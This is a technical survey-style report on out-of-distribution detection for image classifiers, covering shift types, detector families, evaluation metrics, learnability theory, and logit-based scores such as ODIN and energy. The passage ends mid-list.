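# Out-of-distribution detection in deep learning: model-based methods, threshold-based methods and label shift

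## The task, the terms and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained neural network is too unlike the training data for the network's output to be trusted. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns every picture to a class on the list, often with high probability.

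In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave an early demonstration that a network can assign higher probabilities to its predictions on inputs from outside its task than to its own mistakes. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misread 1.69% of the test digits. Then they fed it typeface characters from a different collection, and it still assigned each one to a digit. The average probability was 92% for these characters and 91% for random noise, compared with 86% for the digits it misread.

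Larger networks have the same weakness. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assembled 2,000 clear photographs of things outside the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, keeping only those that one widely used network labelled with high confidence. The photographs also fooled other networks. Because they were chosen for being hard, they show that the failure exists and carries over between networks, but give little indication of how common it is. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks of one architecture and found that accuracy on the known classes did not reliably predict OOD detection performance, so improving classification may not fix the problem.

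### From logits to a threshold

An image passes through the classifier layer by layer. The activations in a late layer form a vector of numbers, the features, which amount to a compressed description of the image. From the features the final layer computes one number per class, the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

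These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for an unknown class. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the inflated confidence to the exponential, because small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a lot. For example, if a classifier for zebra, impala and buffalo gives a photograph logits of 6, 2 and 1, the probability of zebra is 98%. Logits of 3, −1 and −2 also give zebra 98%, because only the differences between logits count. A strong response to zebra stripes and a weak one can therefore produce the same probability.

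A detector condenses all this into a single number, the score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$x \text{ is OOD if } S(x) \ge \tau, \text{ and in-distribution (ID) otherwise.}$$

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses this form of the rule, in which a higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. The rest of this report follows the same convention, though many papers use the opposite sign. The simplest score is the negative of the largest softmax probability, so an unconfident prediction scores high. Another is the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. The threshold is usually set so that 5% of held-out ID images score above it.

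Both scores are only proxies for whether an input is OOD, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues. Low confidence means that the network does not clearly favor one known label, which also happens with an ordinary photograph of an ambiguous object. Distant features mean that the network represents the image unusually, but an image from a new class can still have features close to those of the known classes. The paper concludes that using classifiers trained only on ID data for OOD detection is fundamentally misconceived. That seems to understate how useful the scores are, since a proxy can still rank inputs well, but the paper is right about what they measure.

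### Three kinds of change after deployment

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a photograph when they sense heat or motion. Suppose a team trains a classifier to identify zebra, impala and buffalo in photographs from one reserve and then uses it in another.

If an aardvark walks past a camera and the classifier's list of species doesn't include aardvarks, the animal belongs to a new class and any species the classifier names will be wrong. A longer list makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out. SpeciesNet, a public system, learned about 2,000 classes from over 60 million images, but *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts it among the classifiers that cannot detect when an animal is outside their list.

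The second reserve also has different cameras and thicker bush, so its zebras look different in the pictures. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change in appearance while the classes stay the same. The correct answer is still "zebra", but the classifier may well miss it because camera-trap models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals" (*Democratising Camera Trap AI*, 2026).

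Finally, suppose zebras make up half the photographs from the first reserve and a tenth of those from the second, but the zebra pictures themselves look the same. This is label shift, in which the class proportions $p(y)$ change but the distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) contrasts this with covariate shift, where $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a class given the image, stays fixed. Under label shift that probability can change. For example, during an epidemic, the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease than they were the year before.

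Real deployments mix the three kinds of shift. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the collapse in some models' accuracy in a new region to both new backgrounds and unseen species. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, also lists the relative frequencies of the animals among the things that vary between camera traps.

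A detector should normally flag an input from a new class, such as the aardvark, and accept a familiar class under new conditions, such as the oddly lit zebra. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the mainstream position, and says the detector should catch inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. The "should not" allows for exceptions. In medical imaging, for example, a hospital may want the model to refuse any scan that departs from the training conditions, in which case the detector should flag covariate shift too.

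Label shift changes only the proportions of the classes. Each photograph of a zebra is as typical as before, so the detector should not flag it. The detector's error rates may still change, because some classes cross the threshold more often than others. When Guarrera and colleagues varied the class proportions in simulation, the overall rate of false alarms changed with them.

Papers in this area use these terms inconsistently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from training. That definition includes covariate shift and, read literally, label shift. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a camera-trap classifier named the species correctly in 90.1% of images from "out-of-distribution" datasets, which implies that the species were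 known ones. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes. Here, label shift means a change in the proportions of the known classes, which in medical imaging is also called "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift", according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Below, OOD refers to new classes unless the text says otherwise.

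### Two families of detector

A threshold-based method computes a score from a trained classifier's outputs or features and applies a cut-off, without changing the classifier. A model-based method trains or alters a model to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The model can be a classifier retrained to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, or a generative model, which learns what the training images look like instead of how to label them.

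Neither "model-based" nor "threshold-based" is a standard name, and the second is slightly misleading because model-based methods also end in a threshold. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers on a large side collection of unrelated images, pushing the probabilities on those images towards an even spread over the classes. They then used the same softmax score and the same kind of cut-off as before. The families differ in what happens before the score is computed. This matters in practice because a threshold-based method can be added to a classifier already in use, whereas retraining a large classifier may cost too much.

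Surveys cut the field up in other ways. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate training-driven from training-agnostic methods, which comes close to the division between model-based and threshold-based. Yang and colleagues sort by mechanism instead. Their classification-based methods rely mainly on a classifier, density-based methods estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, and distance-based methods measure how far it lies from the known classes. A smaller reconstruction-based group checks how well a model can rebuild the input. Five methods show how the schemes line up:

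| Method | Lu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability of a trained classifier | training-agnostic | classification-based | threshold-based |
| Mahalanobis distance: how far the features lie from each class average, allowing for their spread | training-agnostic | classification-, density- and distance-based | threshold-based |
| Outlier Exposure: fine-tuning on unrelated images | training-driven | classification-based | model-based |
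| CIDER: training that packs each class tightly in feature space | training-driven | distance-based | model-based |
| MoodCat: masking part of an image and judging the reconstruction | training-driven | reconstruction-based | model-based |

A method called "distance-based" may or may not require retraining the classifier, and a single survey can list the same method under three headings.

Some methods are hard to assign to one family. Some of the detectors that Guarrera and colleagues call learning-based fit a small anomaly model to a classifier's outputs. This report counts these as threshold-based because they leave the classifier unchanged. Lu and colleagues class test-time adaptation as training-agnostic even when it updates the network on incoming data, but this report counts the versions that do so as model-based. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, points out that the two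 families can also be combined by applying a better score to a better-trained classifier.

### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a detector has scored ten photographs from the second reserve. The numbers are invented.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Six photographs of known species (ID) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 |
| Four photographs of new species (OOD) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

The ID photograph at 0.80 might be a zebra at night, half out of the frame.

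With the threshold at 0.40, one of the six ID photographs scores at or above it, so the false alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, is 1/6, or 17%. One of the four OOD photographs scores below it, so the missed detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, is 1/4, or 25%. Moving the threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other. At 0.30 the detector flags all four OOD photographs, but the false alarm rate rises to 2/6, or 33%. At 0.85 there are no false alarms, but the detector misses three of the four OOD photographs.

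AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half (*In or Out?*, 2023), so it can be computed by counting pairs. Here, four OOD and six ID photographs make 24 pairs. The OOD photograph at 0.90 scores higher than all six ID photographs, those at 0.70 and 0.50 score higher than five each, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than four and ties with one. The total is 6 + 5 + 5 + 4.5 = 20.5, which gives an AUROC of 20.5/24, or about 85%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector would reach 100%.

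Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured 85% for their digit classifier against the typeface characters. The 92% average confidence was useless as an estimate of how likely the network was to be right, but the ranking was still informative because genuine digits tended to get even higher probabilities. Nearly all threshold-based detection depends on the ranking being usable even when the probabilities are bad.

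Plain accuracy would be a poor measure. If one photograph in a hundred shows a new species, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. AUROC and the two error rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, but for the same reason they don't show how many alarms will be correct. On 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of new species, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and a 25% missed detection rate raises 75 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Some papers therefore add AUPR, the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of OOD inputs caught. AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so values from test sets with different proportions are hard to compare.

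"FPR at 95% TPR", often shortened to FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which class an author calls positive. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) call ID inputs positive, so the FPR is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so the FPR is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD inputs.

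The two quantities can differ widely for the same detector. With only ten photographs, 100% has to stand in for 95%. Accepting every ID photograph means missing 75% of the new species, while catching every new species means false alarms on 33% of the known ones. The two quantities can also be nearly equal. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Liang and colleagues report an FPR of 34.7% on one OOD test set, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over several. These figures measure opposite errors, so their similarity does not mean that one result replicates the other.

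Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complained in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers cite one another but switch between the two meanings without explanation. The ID-positive version is still used, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). This report uses it too, under the plainer name "missed detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate", and gives results of the other kind as the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

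## What theory says about when detection is possible

Suppose an engineer knew two things exactly: $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the probability density of images from the known classes, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, the density of the OOD images the detector will meet. If a share $\pi$ of incoming images are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular image is one of them:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

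The probability that an image $x$ is out-of-distribution rises with the likelihood ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and depends on the image only through this ratio, so the ratio is the best possible score. The mixing proportion $\pi$ affects only where to put the threshold.

The ratio also gives the fewest missed detections at any chosen false alarm rate, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Flagging a small region of images adds false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}$ and detections in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}$, so a detector with a fixed false alarm rate should flag the regions with the highest ratio first.

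The training images provide information only about $p_{\text{in}}$, so every detector relies on some assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$, explicit or implicit.

### What each family assumes about OOD images

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out the assumption behind several methods. It treats two scores as equivalent if they rank all images in the same order, because they then have the same AUROC and error rates.

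The simplest use of a generative model is to flag images with low density, which means scoring by $1/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. That is the likelihood ratio with $p_{\text{out}}$ held constant, as if OOD images were uniform noise. An aardvark at a waterhole looks nothing like television static, and Bitterwolf and colleagues see little reason why separating natural images from noise should help to separate them from other natural images. Even a perfect $p_{\text{in}}$ can be the wrong score. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, took one generative model as the true ID distribution and photographs of celebrities as OOD. The exact density reached an AUROC of 96%, and a cruder model fitted to samples from it reached 98%. (Trained density models also have worse failures, which a later section covers.)

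Training on outliers replaces the constant with a sample of OOD images. With unlimited data, a network trained to separate ID images from a set of outliers learns the correct density ratio for those outliers. If the OOD images in deployment come from a different distribution, the detector is still optimal for the training outliers but may not be for the new ones.

Outlier Exposure, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, computes something slightly different. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an image is ID and not a training outlier, $m(x)$ the largest class probability given that it is ID, and $K$ the number of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the largest softmax probability of an ideally trained network is

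$$q(x)\left[m(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right] + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

Suppose there are three known species and two photographs. The first photograph is almost certainly of a known species but hard to name, with $q = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$. The second has $q = 0.6$ and $m = 0.95$. The formula gives scores of 0.48 and 0.70, so the detector flags the first photograph before the second, although the second is four times as likely to be an outlier. Giving outliers a separate class and using its probability as the score avoids this problem and recovers the ratio. In experiments, the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way, so the distortion seems to matter little in practice.

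An ordinary classifier has no $q(x)$ at all. It estimates

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

If an image becomes a thousand times less probable under every known class, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ falls a thousandfold and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Outlier Exposure's formula reduces to the softmax score when $q$ is equal for all images, that is, when the likelihood ratio carries no information. The softmax score works only to the extent that OOD images happen to fall where several known classes have similar probability given the image. This makes precise the criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

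Label shift also changes the ideal ratio, because $p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ contains the class proportions. If zebras fall from half of the known animals to a tenth, $p_{\text{in}}$ at a picture that is clearly of a zebra falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the ratio rises fivefold. The best detector for the second reserve would therefore flag zebra-like images more readily, even though the zebras look the same as before. Adjusting for this requires the new proportions, which are hard to identify when a new species arrives at the same time.

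### No score works against every OOD distribution

Zhang and colleagues proved that for practically any score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance, even if its designer knows $p_{\text{in}}$ exactly. The argument is short:

1. A score compresses an image into one number, so many different images share each value.
2. Group the ID images by their score. Build a new distribution by leaving the total probability of each group alone and moving probability between images inside the groups.
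3. The new distribution differs from the old one, but its scores have exactly the same distribution.
4. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of both. The detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and the AUROC is 50%.

Their illustration uses points in a plane, with a round Gaussian cloud as the ID distribution and low density as the score. The density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. If every point moves along its circle around the centre to the diagonal line, the cloud becomes a line, which is obvious on a plot. But the detector scores each point separately, and the distances haven't changed, so the scores stay the same.

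The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a different score, such as the distance from the diagonal, would easily detect that change, and the proof doesn't show how often a given score fails on the OOD images people care about. The distributions in the general proof also consist of the same images as the ID distribution, in different proportions, which resembles label shift much more than the appearance of a new class such as aardvarks. If a score has the same distribution within every known class, changing the class proportions doesn't change its overall distribution. This is desirable for a detector that should ignore label shift.

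### What overlap costs

Some errors are unavoidable even with the ideal ratio. For example, if ID inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the ratio is $r(x) = e^{2x-2}$. This increases with $x$, so the best detector flags large numbers. For an even mix of ID and OOD inputs, the best threshold is $x = 1$, halfway between the means. It wrongly flags 15.9% of ID inputs and misses 15.9% of OOD inputs. More data or computation cannot lower the overall error rate, because a value such as 1.2 can come from either source.

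| Distance between the means | Best AUROC | Lowest error on an even mix | Missed detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 31% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 16% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

Overlap does more damage when the detector has to be learned. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, applied to OOD detection the framework that theorists use for ordinary classification. A domain is a pair of ID and OOD distributions together with the share $\pi$ of OOD inputs. An algorithm $A$ receives a training set $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples, and no OOD examples, and picks a detector from a set $\mathcal{H}$. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of detector $h$ on domain $D$. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if a single algorithm satisfies

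$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough ID data the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector available, whichever domain it faces.

Fang and colleagues proved that overlap rules this out when $\pi$ is unknown and $\mathcal{H}$ contains both a detector that makes no errors on ID inputs and one that makes none on OOD inputs. The Gaussian example shows why. A fixed detector's risk is $(1-\pi)$ times its false alarm rate plus $\pi$ times its missed detection rate, so it is linear in $\pi$. The training set holds no information about $\pi$, so the algorithm's expected risk is linear in $\pi$ too. When $\pi$ is near 0, accepting everything has almost no risk, and when $\pi$ is near 1, flagging everything has almost none. An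 algorithm with close to the lowest possible risk at both ends would therefore have risk close to zero for every $\pi$, but at $\pi = 1/2$ no detector's risk is below 15.9%.

If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the threshold with the lowest total error moves from 1 to 3.3. This change cuts total error from 15.9% to just under 1%, but the detector then misses 90% of OOD inputs.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC. These results hold even though AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, because the best ranking of inputs depends on the OOD distribution. Suppose the OOD mean could be either 2 or −2. Scoring by $x$ gives an AUROC of 92% in the first case and 8% in the second. Scoring by $|x|$ gives 85.5% in both, and no ranking does better on an even mix of the two.

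A detector can still be useful when detection is not learnable. For example, flagging every input above 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% and catches 64% of the OOD inputs centred at 2. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also points out that detection can be learnable for some overlapping distributions if $\pi$ is known in advance.

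### Conditions that make learning possible

The obvious remedy is to require that ID and OOD inputs never coincide. Formally, the support of a distribution is the set of points around which every neighbourhood has positive probability, and the condition is

$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{in}}) \cap \text{supp}(p_{\text{out}}) = \emptyset$$

This can serve as a strict definition of OOD, but it isn't enough for learning. Fang and colleagues showed that for detectors based on fully connected networks, detection under this condition is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel has about $10^{7398}$ possible values. I don't find that reassuring, because an algorithm can succeed in a finite space by memorising, accepting exactly the inputs it has seen and flagging the rest, and no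 training set will cover that many images.

Garov and Chaudhuri extended the negative result to detectors of any kind. Infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions are consistent with any finite training set, so an input the algorithm has not seen could be ID or OOD. A detector that guards against every such pair must flag a large share of ID inputs. The proof also refuted Fang and colleagues' conjecture that, when a perfect detector exists, limiting the flexibility of the detectors is enough to make detection possible.

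What helps is an assumption about how the two distributions are arranged:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable from ID data alone? | Can one fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | Not in general |
| A known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how sharply the ID or the OOD density can change | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
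| A convex ID region (one with no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | Not in general | Not in general |
| A convex ID region over which the ID data have a density | Yes | Not in general |

If a gap separates the ID and OOD regions, a detector can draw a ball around each training example with a radius equal to the gap, accept any input inside a ball and flag the rest. No OOD input can fall inside a ball, so the detector never misses one, and false alarms decline as more examples fill in the ID region. Nearest-neighbour detectors do something close to this with a network's features. The same approach helps if the OOD density cannot change sharply. The density must then be low close to the ID region, so small balls around the training examples admit few OOD inputs.

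Both algorithms need the gap or the limit as an input, and nobody can tell a camera-trap team how far aardvarks lie from impala.

### Whether near-OOD images are separate

The assumption that in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap is plausible for far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, even with infinitely many samples. They add that the assumption cannot be tested.

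Near-OOD images can overlap with in-distribution images even when the classes themselves don't. An animal is either an impala or some other antelope, but a night photograph of a hind leg could show either. Both densities are then positive at the same image, and the strict definition fails. Fang and colleagues accept that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and both of their papers leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible. A workable definition has to tolerate a little overlap. Two Gaussians always overlap, for example, but with means ten standard deviations apart, the lowest possible error on an even mix is about 3 in 10 million.

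Even when two sets of images are separated, a network's outputs for them may not be. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O, the deceptive photographs described earlier, as an example of separated data, yet those photographs fooled several networks. A network can map two different images to the same features, and any score computed from those features is then the same for both. Retraining the network can in principle restore the distinction, which is the clearest theoretical argument for model-based methods.

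### When class labels help

Garov and Chaudhuri mostly ignore class labels in their learnability results. They show that when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, an algorithm can detect OOD inputs first and then classify the rest, provided that each task is learnable separately. Labels can still matter for a network trained on limited data, because they influence which features it learns.

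In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) treated the training images as a graph. Without labels, the edge between two images is weighted by how likely it is that cropping, blurring or recolouring the same original would produce both. Labels add edges between images of the same class. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, and each OOD image gets features based on its similarity to the ID images. Du and colleagues then derived a lower bound on how much labels help a linear classifier separate ID from OOD features. The bound grows as the OOD images become more similar to the ID images. Far-OOD images tend to separate without labels, so labels add little.

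Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with and without labels. On near-OOD images from CIFAR-10, labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%, while on house numbers it was almost 100% either way. These figures come from linear classifiers trained on examples of the same OOD data, which a real detector would not have. When Du and colleagues trained the linear classifier on unrelated images instead, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by more, 12.3 percentage points, but only to 67.7%. Labels can thus add useful information to the features that is still hard to find without examples of the OOD data. The theorem is also somewhat indirect, since it compares upper bounds on the two error rates and not the rates themselves.

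### From the theorems to natural images

None of these results predicts how well a particular detector will work on particular photographs. The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, in which an adversary may choose the pair of distributions after seeing the algorithm, and camera traps face no such adversary. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that analysing average cases might give more favourable results, and they acknowledge that their positive results generally fall short of explaining why detectors succeed in practice.

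The theorems also assume that a detector judges one input at a time, after training on ID data alone. A team that collects a month of photographs before deciding could estimate the share of OOD images from the whole batch. This would remove the obstacle an unknown $\pi$ creates when ID and OOD data overlap. The estimate becomes harder if the proportions of the known species have also changed.

Fang and colleagues proved that no single OOD detection algorithm works for all possible distributions. Natural images occupy a tiny and highly structured part of that space, so experiments are needed to determine whether one method could do well on most of the OOD images that occur in practice.

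## Experiments on unchanged classifiers: scores from the outputs

The easiest way to test a score on natural images is to use an existing classifier. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and runs it on test images of the known classes and on images from another dataset. Each score applies a different formula to the same outputs. Classification accuracy cannot change, so if one score misses fewer OOD images than another, the difference comes from the formula. The scores in this section use only the logits, or the quantities that take their place in image-text models.

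### The largest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel started this line of work with the softmax score, $-\max_i p_i$. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 only on familiar images, so the largest probability should tend to be lower on unfamiliar ones. The score detected photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% on a CIFAR-100 classifier.

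The score was weak in some of the same paper's experiments on text. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics reached only 75% on posts from five held-out topics. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text reached 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their baseline still "nontrivial to surpass".

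### ODIN

ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the softmax score but makes two changes. The first divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Classifiers train at $T = 1$, while ODIN often uses 1,000. At such a high temperature all the probabilities crowd around $1/K$, and the largest is approximately

$$\max_i p_i(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\ell_{\max} - \bar{\ell}\right)$$

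where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average logit. The score then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas at $T = 1$ it depends mostly on the closest competitors.

Suppose a classifier for impala, gazelle, zebra and buffalo gives an impala logits of 5, 4, −5 and −5, because impala and gazelles look alike. It gives an aardvark 3.5, 1, 1 and 1. At $T = 1$ the top probabilities are 73% for the impala and 80% for the aardvark, so the detector would flag the impala first. At $T = 1000$ they are 0.2513 and 0.2505. The impala now scores higher, as it should, and the gap can be tiny because only the order matters. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a real network. A dog from CIFAR-10 got a cat logit close to its dog logit and much lower ones for vehicles, while an OOD image got one large logit and others that were close to each other.

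The second change alters the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x;T)\right)$$

This moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. To a first approximation, the log probability rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Known images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more, which separates them further from out-of-distribution images. Each image needs an extra backward and forward pass.

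On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN cut the missed detection rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for cropped images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a different network architecture, the rate fell from 38.9% to 23.4% on the same test. ODIN helped far less with near-OOD images. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, the missed detection rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the AUROC rose from 76.6% to 77.8%.

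The main results also come from a favourable set-up, because Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. Nobody would have such images for a species that has yet to appear. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) pointed out this dependence on OOD data and changed the search for $\varepsilon$ to avoid it. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little, which weakens the objection somewhat.

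### The maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax altogether:

$$S_{\text{max-logit}}(x) = -\max_i \ell_i$$

They were concerned about datasets with many similar classes. If a photograph of a dog fits five breeds equally well, with a logit of 10 for each and much lower logits for all other classes, the largest softmax probability is only 20%. This low score suggests that the photograph is out-of-distribution, even though five of its logits are high. The maximum logit is still 10, as it would be if only one breed fitted.

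On CIFAR-10 the change barely raised the average AUROC, from 90.08% with softmax to 90.22%. With ImageNet as the known classes the average rose from 85.2% to 87.2%, and with Places365, a dataset of 365 scene types, it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of the Places365 gain came from one test set of computer-generated blobs. For photographs of scene types missing from Places365, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

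The maximum logit also works for classifiers that assign several labels to one image, where the class probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying a softmax to such a classifier lowered the AUROC by 19.6% on one dataset.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits and keeps their size:

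$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j/T}$$

The name comes from physics, where the same expression defines free energy. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, which is exactly what the softmax divides out. At $T = 1$, taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

$$-E(x) = \ell_{\max} - \log p_{\max}$$

The energy score is therefore closely tied to the maximum logit. The sum contains the term $e^{\ell_{\max}/T}$ and other positive terms, so it is larger than that term alone. It has $K$ terms, none larger than that one, so it is at most $K e^{\ell_{\max}/T}$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $T$ gives the bound that Guarrera and colleagues state:

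$$\ell_{\max} < -E(x) \le \ell_{\max} + T\log K$$

At $T = 1$ the two scores can differ by at most 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand.

Two images with logits of (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) have the same gaps between their logits, so the top class gets a softmax probability of about 0.9995 in both cases. No threshold on the softmax score can separate them. Their energies are about −10.0 and −3.0, so the energy score rates the second image as more likely to be OOD. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real data, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

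At a given maximum logit, ambiguity lowers the softmax probability but raises $-E$. The energy score therefore ranks an image that fits several classes as more familiar than one that fits a single class. The dog that matches five breeds has an energy of about −11.6, compared with −10 for a dog that matches only one.

### Why logit size helps, and when it misleads

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Images with the patterns the network learned to use tend to activate those features strongly, which produces one or more large logits. An unfamiliar image often activates them weakly, so its logits stay small even if one is clearly larger than the rest.

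Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Training tends to lower the energy of training images because it raises the correct logit, which usually dominates the sum. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves its loss unchanged and shifts its energy by that number, so two classifiers with identical predictions can rank images by energy in completely different ways. The evidence that logit size is useful is empirical, and a good result on one network doesn't guarantee the same on another.

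Their results are consistent with this. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, energy cut the average missed detection rate over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but the AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Most of the gain was at the particular threshold that allows 5% false alarms. On two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers, the softmax score had the higher AUROC. (Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with an energy loss, which makes a model-based method.)

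Logit size can mislead in several ways:

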